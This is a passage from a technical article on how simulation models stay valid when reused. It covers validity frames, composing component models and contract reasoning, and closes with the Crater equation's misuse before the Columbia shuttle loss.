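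To determine the validity frame, Van Mierlo and colleagues measured a real resistor at an ambient temperature of 50 °C and simulated the simple model in the same circuit from 0 to 100 volts. The measured currents followed the model's straight line at first, then departed from it. With a tolerance of 0.001 amperes, the simple model was valid up to 48.1 volts.

The paper also prints the tolerance as 0.1 amperes, but that value cannot have produced the result. Its graph of the error ends at 0.018 amperes, so the simple model would have passed up to 100 volts with the larger tolerance. At 48.1 volts the current is about 0.19 amperes, so a tolerance of 0.001 amperes is about half a percent of the current, while 0.1 amperes is about half of it.

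If self-heating causes the departure, a short calculation shows how the range depends on the tolerance. The power is $V^2/R$, so the temperature rise and the relative change in resistance both grow with the square of the voltage. The error in the current is this relative change times the current itself:

$$e \approx \frac{V}{R}\cdot\frac{\alpha V^2}{R\,K_d} = \frac{\alpha V^3}{R^2 K_d}$$

Doubling the range therefore increases the error eightfold. Starting from the measured limit, a tolerance of 0.008 amperes would extend the range to about 96 volts, and a tolerance of 0.0001 amperes would shrink it to about 22 volts. These figures are rough, but because the limit depends on the tolerance, the frame should store the error at each voltage as well as the limit. Van Mierlo and colleagues suggest using this error curve to judge whether an application can tolerate some "stretch" beyond the range.

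The MSL resistor's own check would detect none of this because it tests only the temperature factor. That factor stays at its 50 °C value whatever the voltage, so the simulation would run to 100 volts without a message.

The 48.1-volt limit also applies to this particular setup, not to the formula in general. If a user connected the heat port to a component that stores heat, the simulation would include self-heating and the simple formula would hold at higher voltages. The limit also depends on the ambient temperature and on how long the voltage is applied, since a resistor hardly warms up during a one-millisecond pulse.

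The library component represents resistors of every size, but the frame describes one physical part. That part dissipates 9.3 watts at 48.1 volts, while a 25-ohm resistor of the same construction would reach the same power at only 15 volts. A frame for the library component would have to express the limit in terms of resistance, power and cooling, and would need measurements of enough different resistors to support it.

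### The high-pass filter

Van Mierlo and colleagues then tested whether frames help in designing a circuit. The circuit was a high-pass filter, which lets fast-changing signals through and weakens slow ones. Its cut-off frequency, at which the output falls to about 71 percent of the input voltage, had to be near 460 hertz. The filter had to work at frequencies up to 1 megahertz and amplitudes up to 100 volts, in surroundings between 20 and 50 °C.

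An automated search looked for a circuit with exactly one resistor, one capacitor and one inductor, using ideal models of all three. The resulting circuit met the requirement almost perfectly in simulation, but the measured response of the real circuit was significantly different.

The team blamed the resistor model, which they had used outside both of its validity ranges. The current exceeded the model's limit at the ambient temperature, and the range also shrank quickly as the frequency rose towards 10 megahertz.

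Self-heating alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch. In the simulated comparison of the resistor models, it changed the current by about 6 percent, at what must have been nearly 100 volts. A resistance change of that size alters a simple filter's response by about half a decibel at most, which would hardly show on the paper's graph, with its range of 10 to −60 decibels. High-frequency effects may have contributed more, and so may the coil and capacitor. Real coils have some resistance and capacitance, and real capacitors have some inductance, but the team built no frames for these two parts.

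The search could then either keep the simple models within their ranges, possibly with more components, or use more detailed models with wider ranges. The final design did some of both, switching to a second-order filter and using the detailed resistor model. This time the simulated and measured results were similar.

Because the circuit and the resistor model changed together, we can't tell which change produced the agreement. If simulating the original circuit with the detailed resistor model had reproduced the disappointing measurements, the ideal resistor model would have been at fault. Simulating the new circuit with the ideal resistor model would have shown whether the new circuit needed the detailed one. The experiment shows that designers who used the frame information reached a valid design, but it doesn't show that the information was crucial, as the paper claims.

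### Between the tested points

Replicative validity requires agreement in every experiment the frame allows, but nobody can test all the voltages between 0 and 48.1. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate terms for what is true of a model's validity, what has been tested and what has been concluded. The abstract validity frame is the set of all conditions in which the model is valid. The concrete validity frame contains the conditions in which it has passed a test, and the concrete invalidity frame contains those in which it has failed one. From these two concrete frames, the engineer derives an inferred validity frame, which should come as close as possible to the abstract one.

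They measured a resistor at five temperatures and compared the results with two models, one with constant resistance and one with temperature-dependent resistance. A model passed a test if its predicted resistance was within 0.1 ohms of the measured value, a threshold they call "very naive". The temperature-dependent model passed all five tests, so they inferred that it was valid from 31 to 180 °C. The constant model failed at 180 °C, so they inferred a range of 31 to 144 °C for it.

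The constant model's true upper limit could be anywhere between 144 and 180 °C. Testing at 162 °C would halve this range, and five tests in total, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to about 1 °C. This method needs the recorded failure, because without it the range would have no upper bound.

Model failures between two successful tests are harder to notice. Suppose a resistor's true resistance rises 0.2 ohms above the model's constant value halfway between two tested temperatures, then falls back. The model passes at both temperatures, so the inferred range includes temperatures where the model is out of tolerance. Similarly, a simple model of a machine on rubber feet can agree with tests at 10 and 20 vibrations per second but fail to predict that the machine shakes violently at 15.

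Physical knowledge can rule out some of these surprises. If the error can only grow with temperature, a model that passes at 144 °C also passes at every temperature between there and the lowest one tested. But that is another assumption about the part, and a user can judge the inferred range only if the author records the assumption.

Measuring a system also disturbs it, so Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin treat the system and its instruments as a single object. An ammeter with an internal resistance of 1 ohm, in series with the 250-ohm resistor at 48.1 volts, lowers the current by about 0.0008 amperes, which is most of the 0.001-ampere tolerance. The meter would therefore move the measured limit considerably unless the simulated circuit included it.

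### The cost of measuring a range

Testing every combination of ten voltages, ten temperatures and ten frequencies takes 1,000 experiments. If the resistor needs ten minutes to settle each time, the full set takes about a week of continuous work. Adding ten values each for humidity and age brings the total to 100,000 experiments and nearly two years. Even two settings for each of the 29 constraints on the falling ball would give more than 500 million combinations.

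Varying one factor at a time takes much less work than varying several together, and Van Mierlo and colleagues report separate limits for temperature and frequency. But a model can pass both tests and still fail when the two effects occur together. If heating and high frequency each cause an error of 0.0008 amperes in the same direction, the total of 0.0016 exceeds a tolerance of 0.001, even though each error alone is within it.

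Engineers can also run fewer tests by covering only the extreme combinations. Five factors have 32 such combinations, which is manageable, but the results cover the interior only if the error is largest at the extremes. Engineers can also replace the real part with a more detailed model, as Van Mierlo and colleagues allow. Simulations take little effort, but the resulting bound, like the one for $F = ma$, covers only the difference between two models.

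Reasoning can replace some experiments. Biglari and Denil, in a paper described below, repeat an example by Cederbladh and others about braking a heavy machine. If the machine cannot brake safely at 15,220 kilograms on a 19-degree slope, heavier machines on steeper slopes will also fail. If it can brake safely at 22,330 kilograms on a 6-degree slope, so can lighter machines on gentler slopes. *Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) develops algorithms for reusing stored experiments.

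The two braking tests still leave a large gap, between a downhill force of about 23 kilonewtons in the successful test and about 49 in the failed one. An 18,000-kilogram machine on a 12-degree slope experiences about 37 kilonewtons, so neither test settles that case. An engineer could extend the successful result to any combination of mass and slope that produces less than 23 kilonewtons, including heavier machines on very gentle slopes, but only by assuming that the downhill force is all that matters. That assumption would fail on a long descent that overheats the brakes.

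The effort is more worthwhile if people use the frame often. In *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation*, Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues (2020) stored frames as machine-readable records for parts of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Software then generated tests from the recorded ranges. In a test with random inputs, the output of one safety function left its guaranteed range at 80, 490 and 520 milliseconds. This means that either the component or the recorded range is wrong.

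Van Acker and colleagues acknowledge that frames move work from testing to design, so the net benefit depends on reuse. They also warn that faulty or incomplete records produce nonsensical tests. One of their own examples is incomplete because it divides the distance to the car ahead into two classes, 0 to 25 metres and 26 to 100 metres, although the signal can take fractional values. A distance of 25.5 metres belongs to neither class, so software that picks test cases from the classes would never try it.

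Another entry lists a root-mean-square error of 0.55 for the model's velocity, which is a kind of average over the test. An error of 5.5 during 1 percent of the test and zero otherwise would give the same value, and in a braking car that 1 percent could be the part that matters. Malak and Paredis would instead require an upper bound on the error.

A frame also needs maintenance, because changing the model can invalidate earlier results. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* (2024) describes how to develop models and their frames together, so that a library holds related variants of a model along with their ranges. It demonstrates this with a simulation test bench for a small vehicle. Code also exists for MSDL's Validity Frame Language, *VaFL*, but by early 2026 its files had not changed for about two years. Most of this work comes from researchers at the University of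 Antwerp, and the examples are small, so the effort needed to build and maintain frames for a whole industrial library remains unknown.

### Validity judged by decisions

Choosing a tolerance is difficult when nobody knows how a model's error will affect the final result. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, compare decisions instead. A simple model is valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a more detailed one:

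$$\mathcal{V} = \{\,x : D(m_h(x)) = D(m_s(x))\,\}$$

Here $x$ is a situation, $m_h$ and $m_s$ are the detailed and simple models, and $D$ is the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. This resembles Law's definition of validity, except that the detailed model replaces the real system. If the decision is a number, such as how hard to brake, the method still needs a tolerance for the difference between the two decisions.

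The example is a car that decides whether to change lanes on a three-lane motorway with six cars around it. The detailed model gives every car its own controller, while the simple one assumes constant acceleration for each car. For each surrounding car, the method uses binary search to find the distance at which the two models begin to give the same decision, then does the same for speed and acceleration. Binary search tests the middle of an interval, keeps the half that should contain the limit, and repeats.

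In a simplified version, both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds, then holds its new speed. The gap shrinks by 6.75 metres in three seconds, as the detailed model predicts. The constant-acceleration model assumes that the braking continues and predicts 9 metres. If the rear car changes lanes whenever it expects a gap below 30 metres, the detailed model leads to a lane change at starting distances below 36.75 metres, and the constant-acceleration model at distances below 39 metres.

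The two models therefore lead to different decisions only between 36.75 and 39 metres. At 100 metres the simple model's prediction is just as wrong, but the error doesn't affect the decision. The simple model would fail a conventional tolerance of 1 metre at every distance, although it is good enough for this purpose at almost all of them.

A binary search from 30 to 110 metres would miss the strip where the models disagree. It would test 70, 50, 40 and 35 metres, find that both models give the same decision each time, and continue towards 30. The engineer would conclude that the simple model is valid over the whole interval. The search works only if there is a single limit, with agreement on one side and disagreement on the other. Biglari and Denil assume that the valid region is continuous and that the simple model stays valid for cars farther away. In this example the second assumption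 holds beyond 39 metres, but the models also agree below 36.75 metres, so there are two limits.

Checking more distances would reveal the strip but require more simulations, and the procedure already needs many. With 100 distances, 50 speeds and ten halvings per search, the published procedure would need about 306,000 comparisons for the six cars, and each comparison runs both models. Biglari and Denil acknowledge that simple binary search scales poorly to many parameters and that one case study is not enough to generalise from.

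The result also depends on the decision rule. If a designer raises the minimum gap from 30 to 40 metres, the strip moves to between 46.75 and 49 metres, and a range established for the old rule no longer applies. The method also uses no data from a real motorway, so two models that both omit the same icy patch will agree and count as valid.

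## What happens to validity when components are connected

The ranges in the previous section each describe one component on its own. To find a range for a prediction that combines several models, Malak and Paredis propose a simple rule. The prediction holds at most where the context of the model overlaps with the contexts of all its inputs and parameters:

$$C_P = C_M \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

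Here $C_P$ is the context of the prediction, $C_M$ that of the model, and $C_1$ to $C_n$ those of the inputs and parameters. An input often comes from another model, so the rule also applies to chains of models. Suppose a pump model holds for water between 5 and 60 °C, and a pipe model that uses its output holds between 20 and 90 °C. A prediction from the two can hold only between 20 and 60 °C.

If the overlap is empty, the models cannot work together. Otherwise, the overlap has to pass the same compatibility check as a single model's context, so an engineer designing for 30 to 70 °C would need another pump model. Malak and Paredis noted that the simulation tools of 2004 could not carry validity descriptions through a calculation. They also expected the comparison to become slow for contexts with many variables or irregular shapes.

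The overlap between the components' validity ranges limits what an engineer can claim, but a prediction inside it can still be wrong. A circuit with two resistors shows why.

### Two resistors in series

The measurements in the previous section gave the simple model of a 250-ohm resistor an upper limit of 48.1 volts at an ambient temperature of 50 °C. Suppose an engineer connects two such resistors in series across 100 volts. Each gets

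$$100 \times \frac{250}{250 + 250} = 50\ \text{volts}$$

so both are out of range. The highest supply voltage that keeps both in range is 2 × 48.1 = 96.2 volts. In parallel, each resistor would get the full supply voltage, and the limit would be 48.1 volts. The engineer therefore needs the circuit's equations to translate the components' ranges into a range for the whole.

Those equations come from the same models whose validity is in question. Suppose a fan keeps resistor A at 50 °C while resistor B heats up as in the original measurement. In that measurement, the current at 48.1 volts was 0.001 amperes below the model's 0.1924, so B's resistance was 48.1 / 0.1914 = 251.3 ohms. B's higher resistance changes how the two resistors share the voltage.

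| Resistances | Supply | Across A | Across B | Within 48.1 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 250 ohms | 100 V | 50.0 V | 50.0 V | Neither |
| Both 250 ohms | 96.2 V | 48.1 V | 48.1 V | Both, just |
| A 250, B 251.3 ohms | 96.2 V | 47.98 V | 48.22 V | Only A |
| A 250, B 251.3 ohms | 95.95 V | 47.85 V | 48.1 V | Both, just |

The limit for the pair falls by only a quarter of a volt, because self-heating is still weak at 48.1 volts. But if B also sat next to a hot engine and its resistance rose by 10 percent, the voltage across it would be 96.2 × 275 / 525 = 50.4 volts. The simulation would still show 48.1 volts across each resistor, so a range check on the simulated voltages would pass.

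Now suppose the two resistors share a small housing without a fan. Each warms the other through the air, although no connector in the model carries heat between them. If each resistor warms its neighbour half as much as it warms itself, the resistance rises 1.5 times as much as in the original measurement. The error in the current at 48.1 volts is then 0.0015 amperes instead of 0.001. As this error grows with the cube of the voltage, the limit for each resistor falls to

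$$48.1 \times \left(\frac{1}{1.5}\right)^{1/3} \approx 42.0\ \text{volts}$$

and the limit for the pair falls from 96.2 to 84 volts. An engineer who knows about the problem can switch on the resistors' heat ports and connect them to a model of the housing. But a missing connection looks the same in the diagram whether the parts are well insulated or the engineer forgot about the heat. The assumption that nothing else interferes, which was also on the list for the falling ball, has to be checked again for every new arrangement of the parts.

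The rule can also reject a correct prediction. At 100 volts, two identical uncooled resistors heat up equally, so the voltage at the point between them is still exactly 50 volts. The predicted current is off by slightly more than the tolerance, but an engineer who needs only the midpoint voltage could use the simple model. In *Validating Behavioral Models for Reuse*, Malak and Paredis similarly object that restrictions set by a model's developer can block valid uses the developer did not foresee. They would leave the final judgement to the user, who has to deal with the consequences.

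### Small errors in a loop

Connections can also make a tolerable error much larger. Suppose a loudspeaker plays a signal $u$, and a microphone picks up part of the sound and feeds it back into the amplifier. If a fraction $k$ of the output $y$ returns, then

$$y = u + k\,y, \qquad y = \frac{u}{1-k}$$

With $k$ at 0.9, the output is 10 times the signal. If the real value is 5 percent higher, at 0.945, the output is 18.2 times the signal. With a 5 percent error in the model of the feedback path, the real output is therefore 82 percent above the simulated one. At a real value of 1, the sound grows into the familiar howl until something limits it.

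Every component in this example can be within its own tolerance. To find the tolerance of the whole circuit, we therefore need to know how strongly it amplifies errors as well as the component tolerances.

### What the composability theorems establish

Researchers in military simulation developed a formal theory of such combinations in the early 2000s. *Models, Composability, and Validity* (Weisel, 2004) distinguishes syntactic composability, which means that components can be connected, from semantic composability, which means that the combination makes sense. The two resistors in the housing have matching connectors, so they are syntactically composable. *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation* (Mahmood, 2013) gives the example of a fast-food waiter who takes payment before serving and a customer who is used to table service and pays after eating. Both may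 be accurate models of real people, but when connected they wait for each other forever.

The theory comes from Weisel and his supervisor, Mikel Petty. Its main definitions, as Mahmood summarises them, are:

- A model is a computable function, $y = f(x)$, which gives exactly one output for each input.
- A simulation is a sequence of runs of the model, in which each run passes its memory on to the next.
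- A composition uses the output of one model as the input of another, $h(x) = f(g(x))$.
- A perfect model reproduces perfect observations of the real system.
- A composition is valid if its simulation stays close to that of a perfect model.

In *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection*, Page (2007) adds that the inputs and outputs are lists of whole numbers. Combining computable functions always produces another computable function, so models can be composed freely, but the result may not be useful.

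Connecting valid models does not always produce a valid model, which follows from the definitions and a single counterexample. People sometimes credit Petty with a stronger result. Morse (2021), in the mailing-list message *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, recalled that Petty had proved that nobody can assert anything about the validity of a composition of two valid models. That claim is too strong if taken literally.

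Suppose the perfect models of two parts are $\hat g(x) = x$ and $\hat f(y) = 10y$, and a model counts as valid if its output is wrong by at most 1. The library contains $g(x) = x + 1$, which is just valid, and $f(y) = 10y$, which is perfect. Their composition gives

$$f(g(x)) = 10x + 10$$

instead of $10x$. It is wrong by 10, although one part is within tolerance and the other has no error at all.

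Invalid parts can also form a valid whole. If $g(x) = x + 5$ and $f(y) = 10y - 50$, both parts are invalid, but their errors cancel and the composition is exactly correct. Testing the parts therefore cannot show whether the whole is valid without further information.

This does not rule out proofs about particular compositions. Suppose $g$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_g$ and $f$ by at most $\varepsilon_f$, and $f$ magnifies a difference in its input by at most a factor $L$. The error of the whole then satisfies

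$$|f(g(x)) - \hat f(\hat g(x))| \le L\,\varepsilon_g + \varepsilon_f$$

The first term is the error of $g$ after it has passed through $f$, and the second is the error that $f$ adds. In the counterexample, $L$ is 10, $\varepsilon_g$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_f$ is 0, so the bound is 10. An engineer who needs an error below 1 would need a $g$ ten times as accurate. The bound requires the inputs to $f$ to stay in the region where $L$ and $\varepsilon_f$ are known, so the validity range of $f$ still matters.

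The bound also requires the real system to be the composition of its real parts. If the component models are perfect, the bound is zero, but two perfect models of isolated resistors would still give the wrong current for two resistors that heat each other. The formula compares $f(g(x))$ with $\hat f(\hat g(x))$, and neither expression describes the housing in that case.

The definitions also fit Modelica only loosely, because in $f(g(x))$ information passes only from $g$ to $f$. Two connected resistors in a Modelica model affect each other, so the tool has to solve their equations together, and such equations may have several solutions or none.

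Waites (2021), replying to Morse's message, thought her claim was very likely true in general, but pointed to special cases where more is possible. In one, two effects add up in a differential equation, and a program alternates between them, advancing each separately. Suppose a heater warms a tank by 10 degrees per hour, and the tank cools by 1 degree per hour for each degree it is above room temperature. The tank settles at 10 degrees above the room. If the program alternates six minutes of heating with six minutes of cooling, the tank settles at 9.51 degrees above the room (measured after the cooling). With steps of 36 seconds, it settles at 9.95.

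The error shrinks in proportion to the step, so the user can make it as small as necessary. According to Waites, physicists use the method to calculate the paths of particles in a synchrotron, with one model for the region near the magnets and another for the region far from them. But the result covers only how accurately the program solves the combined equations, so shorter steps will not help if the heater model is wrong.

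Other theorems concern how hard it is to choose components. In 1999, Page and Opper studied the problem of deciding whether some combination of components from a library meets every objective on a list. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even if a description of each component is enough to judge every combination. NP-complete means that every known method requires a search that can grow exponentially in the worst case. A library of 50 components has about $10^{15}$ possible subsets. Petty, Weisel and Roland Mielke later proved the same for a more general problem, which includes the case where two models each meet an objective but their combination does not.

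These results are about selection from a library, and they don't mean that checking one given circuit is hard. They also describe the worst case, so a search may be quick in practice, especially if the engineer knows the structure of the machine and only has to choose between two or three models for each part.

### Contracts and circular reasoning

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, write validity ranges in this form for simulations that test automated cars. The assumption $A$ contains the operating conditions, and the guarantee $G$ contains the accuracy that the model achieves under them. For two connected components, they give the combined contract as

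$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2), \qquad G = G_1 \cap G_2$$

The combination guarantees everything that the two parts guarantee. It also keeps both parts' assumptions, except where one part's guarantee ensures that the other's assumption holds. For example, if a power supply guarantees at most 96 volts, the resistor pair's assumption of at most 96.2 volts is already met.

The reasoning becomes circular if the supply also depends on the resistors. For example, the supply's regulator might keep the voltage at or below 96 volts only while the load draws at most 0.25 amperes, while the resistor pair is guaranteed to draw at most 0.2 amperes only up to 96.2 volts. Each guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, but this does not by itself prove that both limits always hold, because each guarantee depends on the other.

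That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the regulator has burnt out and passes on its full input of 200 volts. The pair then draws 200 / 500 = 0.4 amperes, and both limits are exceeded. Both contracts are still satisfied, because the supply's contract guarantees nothing when the current is above 0.25 amperes, and the resistors' contract guarantees nothing when the voltage is above 96.2 volts.

The formula fails to detect this case when applied to the guarantees as written. Any state with at most 96 volts and 0.2 amperes satisfies both assumptions, so the combined assumption covers every possible state. The combined contract then guarantees these limits unconditionally, even though they do not always hold.

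To avoid the mistake, an engineer first rewrites each guarantee as "the guarantee holds or the assumption fails", a step known as saturation. The combined assumption then leaves out the burnt-out state, so the engineer needs another reason to rule it out. Braun and colleagues define saturation but require it only for a related operation that works out what a missing component would have to guarantee, an omission that matters for components that depend on each other.

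### The first-exit argument

The order of events in time sometimes supplies the missing reason. Suppose the regulator and the resistors both start within their limits. If any of them later exceeds its limits, one must do so first, and both contracts are in force until then. Mathematicians use this reasoning, often called a bootstrap or continuity argument, to control solutions of differential equations.

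For a composed model, the argument starts from the equations together with the error bounds of all the components. These allow a whole set of behaviours, because the error can take any value within its bound. Suppose an analysis shows that every allowed behaviour starts inside all the validity ranges and stays at least a fixed distance from their edges. Then the real system cannot leave the ranges either:

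1. Suppose it did. Because the real trajectory is continuous and starts inside, there is a first moment when it reaches the edge of some range.
2. Before that moment every component was in range, so the real system obeyed all the error bounds.
3. Up to that moment, the real trajectory was therefore one of the allowed behaviours, and all of these keep a fixed distance from the edge.
4. A continuous trajectory cannot keep that distance right up to a moment and be on the edge at that moment. So the real system never reaches it.

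The argument is not circular, because at each moment it relies only on the components having been valid earlier.

Take two electronic modules in one housing, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their temperatures in degrees above the surroundings. Each module's own heat would warm it by at most 24 degrees, a figure that includes the error of the heat model. The heat model is valid only while both modules are less than 40 degrees above the surroundings. Each module also picks up a quarter of its neighbour's excess temperature. With time measured in multiples of a module's warm-up time,

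$$\frac{du_1}{dt} \le -u_1 + 24 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_2, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} \le -u_2 + 24 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_1$$

Let $m$ be the temperature of whichever module is warmer. The other module adds at most a quarter of $m$, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \le 24 - \tfrac{3}{4}m$$

The right-hand side is negative above 32 degrees, so under the bounds, modules that start cold never exceed 32 degrees, which is 8 degrees below the 40-degree limit. By the first-exit argument, the real modules also stay below 40 degrees, even though the bound of 24 degrees was reliable only if they did.

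The conclusion needs every one of its premises.

| Premise | How it can fail for the two modules |
|---|---|
| The system starts inside every range | Someone restarts the machine while one module is still 45 degrees above the surroundings |
| The error bounds hold everywhere in the ranges | An ageing module produces enough heat to warm itself by 31 degrees, so the pair can reach 41 |
| The analysis includes every influence, or a bound on it | Dust blocks the vents, and each module picks up half of its neighbour's excess instead of a quarter, so the pair can reach 48 degrees |
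| The analysis covers every allowed behaviour | An engineer simulates only one module at full load, and misses the higher temperatures with both at full load |
| All allowed behaviours keep a distance from the edges | One allowed behaviour touches 40 degrees; the real system may do the same, and no bound applies after that |
| The real trajectory is continuous | A short circuit makes a voltage jump past its limit without taking any value in between |

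Ordinary simulation runs provide weak support for the fourth premise. If each module's own heat could warm it by 33 degrees, a run with one module at full load and the other switched off would peak at 35.2 degrees. With both at full load, the temperature would approach 44 degrees. An engineer who ran only the first simulation would see a comfortable margin. Even thousands of random runs can miss the worst combination, so establishing the premise requires a calculation that covers all the behaviours at once, such as the inequality for $m$.

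The error bounds must also hold at every moment, not just on average, because a brief large error could push the system outside its validity range.

It is usually safe to assume that temperatures change continuously, because a real object needs time to warm up. Voltages in a circuit model without capacitors can jump, so the argument doesn't apply directly to the regulator and the resistors. If the supply has a capacitor at its output, the voltage changes continuously. Starting from zero, the voltage would have to pass 96.2 volts or the current would have to pass 0.25 amperes before either contract stopped applying. Until then, the contracts keep the voltage at or below 96 volts and the current at or below 0.2 amperes, so neither limit can be passed. The argument rules out a regulator burning out from overload, but not one failing because of a manufacturing defect.

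If the analysis finds an allowed behaviour that leaves the ranges, the real system may still stay inside them, because the error bounds may be wider than the real errors. Changing the range can then help, but a narrower range is not always easier to prove. Suppose the modules' own heat warms them by at most 20 degrees as long as both stay below 25. The bounds then allow up to 20 / 0.75 = 26.7 degrees, which exceeds 25, so the proof fails. If the range is widened to 40 degrees, the limit on warming from the modules' own heat rises to 24, but the proof succeeds.

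### Choosing parts that fit together

All these checks come after somebody has chosen the models. *Compositional modeling* (Falkenhainer and Forbus, 1991) describes a program that chooses them itself. A user describes a machine and asks a question about it, and the program assembles the simplest model that can answer it. In the main example, a steam plant that drives a ship, one question was how a higher fuel/air ratio in the furnace affects the flow of steam in the superheater. The program uses the words in the question to determine that it needs the furnace and the superheater, but perhaps not the propellers.

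The program draws on a library of model fragments, each of which describes one aspect of a part or process. A fragment has four components:

- $I$, the parts and the arrangement it applies to, such as two containers joined by a pipe
- $A$, its simplifying assumptions, such as flow without friction
- $O$, its operating conditions, such as a steady state or a pressure higher in one container than in the other
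- $R$, the equations or other relations that follow

A fragment means that if $I$, $A$ and $O$ hold, so does $R$. Because the assumptions are explicit, the library can contain contradictory models of the same pipe, and the program avoids using them together.

The program also compares the results with the limits of the approximations, and revises the model if one fails. In one example, water flows between two containers with levels of 1.8 and 0.8 metres. The program calculates a Reynolds number above 2,300 and reports that it has to assume turbulent flow. A fragment for liquids also states that the temperature must not exceed the boiling point, a condition missing from SimpleLiquidWater in the Modelica Standard Library.

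Falkenhainer and Forbus assume that the limits of each approximation are known in advance. They consider this realistic for many fields because of long experience with measures such as the Reynolds, Mach and Biot numbers. They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to drop, because working out how much an approximation reduces accuracy can take as much effort as not making it. The program also checks each approximation separately, so it can miss errors that are acceptable individually but too large in total.

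The fragments also depend on how people classify assumptions. Falkenhainer (1991) reports that an earlier classification proved "fundamentally flawed" as the number of models grew, because it mixed up the different roles of assumptions. The replacement separates decisions about how much of the structure to include from those about the point of view, such as which approximations to make.

Malak and Paredis cite this work as an example of describing a model's context with assumption labels. Labels share the weakness they see in prose, which is that the user cannot tell how closely an assumption must hold. Labels are also a poor basis for matching components. Suppose two flow models both carry the label "incompressible". One author accepted air speeds up to Mach 0.3, where the density changes by about 4 percent when the air comes to rest, and the other accepted only Mach 0.1. A program that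 compares labels would find a perfect match, but stated ranges would show that the pair is good only up to Mach 0.1.

The objection applies fully to simplifying assumptions such as "frictionless", but only partly to the method as a whole, because its operating conditions can include numerical limits. Falkenhainer and Forbus mention using the Mach number to decide when a gas flow counts as incompressible.

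Braun and colleagues select models using ranges instead of labels. They give each test case for an automated car a contract, with the driving conditions as the assumption and the required accuracy as the guarantee. A set of models is acceptable if its combined contract assumes no more than the test case provides and guarantees at least as much as the test requires. If several sets qualify, the engineer can choose the one that needs the least computing time.

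Suppose a simple vehicle model is valid for sideways accelerations up to 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, a curve with a radius of 200 metres requires a sideways acceleration of $20^2/200 = 2$ metres per second squared, so the simple model is valid. At the same speed, a curve with a radius of 50 metres requires 8 metres per second squared, so the program has to switch to a more detailed model. If the library has none, the contracts show what the missing model would have to achieve.

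The method assumes that the components' contracts are enough to predict how the combination behaves. Braun and colleagues admit that this is not always true, because coupled systems can behave in unexpected ways and a network between two computers can add delays that don't come from any component. They also expect any description of road traffic to be incomplete, so some sets of models will pass the check and still be invalid. Their paper presents a concept, and they leave open whether it would work for real test cases and large model libraries.

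Engineers can look for such surprises by testing the combination. *Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* describes a prototype that stores each model's behavioural properties with the experiments that demonstrated them. When a user combines models, the software generates new experiments to check whether the properties still hold. The paper's example uses Lotka-Volterra models, which describe how predator and prey populations change over time. If adding a second predator makes the prey die out, the software flags that a property of the original model no longer holds. A biologist then has to decide whether the combined model is wrong or the second predator really would wipe out the prey.

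## Accidents and errors from reuse outside the intended range

Investigators have reconstructed several failures in which engineers reused a model or program under untested conditions. The three below come from spaceflight and the power grid. None involved a Modelica component, but like someone who takes a pipe model from a library, the engineers had to find out under what conditions others had shown the part to work and compare those with their own.

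### Crater and the loss of Columbia

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. During the flight, Boeing engineers had estimated the damage with an equation called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how they used it.

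Crater goes back to a 1966 equation for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. $V$ is the debris's speed perpendicular to the surface, $V^*$ is the minimum speed at which it breaks the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the strength and density of the tile. Engineers normally used the equation on launch day to decide whether small debris, such as ice from the tank, threatened the shuttle.

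Engineers had checked Crater against tests with small pieces of ice and foam, each aimed at a single tile. They did not test larger pieces, because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

| Quantity | Limit for Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches (outside) |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
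| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Volume of the test pieces | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches (outside) |

The foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. During the flight, the engineers used an upper estimate of 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of that piece. The foam was within the equation's limits on shape, density and speed, but its diameter was three times the limit. The limits also allowed pieces larger than any tested. A cylinder 2 inches in diameter and 40 inches long satisfies them, but its volume of 126 cubic inches is 42 times that of the largest test piece.

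Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, so it did not give the engineers false reassurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, it predicted a depth of more than three inches in places where the tile was less than two inches thick. A hole that deep would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry.

The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the depth in the tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative. It also ignored the denser, stronger bottom layer of each tile. They concluded that the foam would have stopped at that layer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had no theoretical or experimental validation for this conclusion.

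So they relied on the equation's safety margin at a size for which nobody had measured it, rather than rejecting the prediction as out of range. Rejecting it would have left them without an estimate or grounds for calling the damage harmless.

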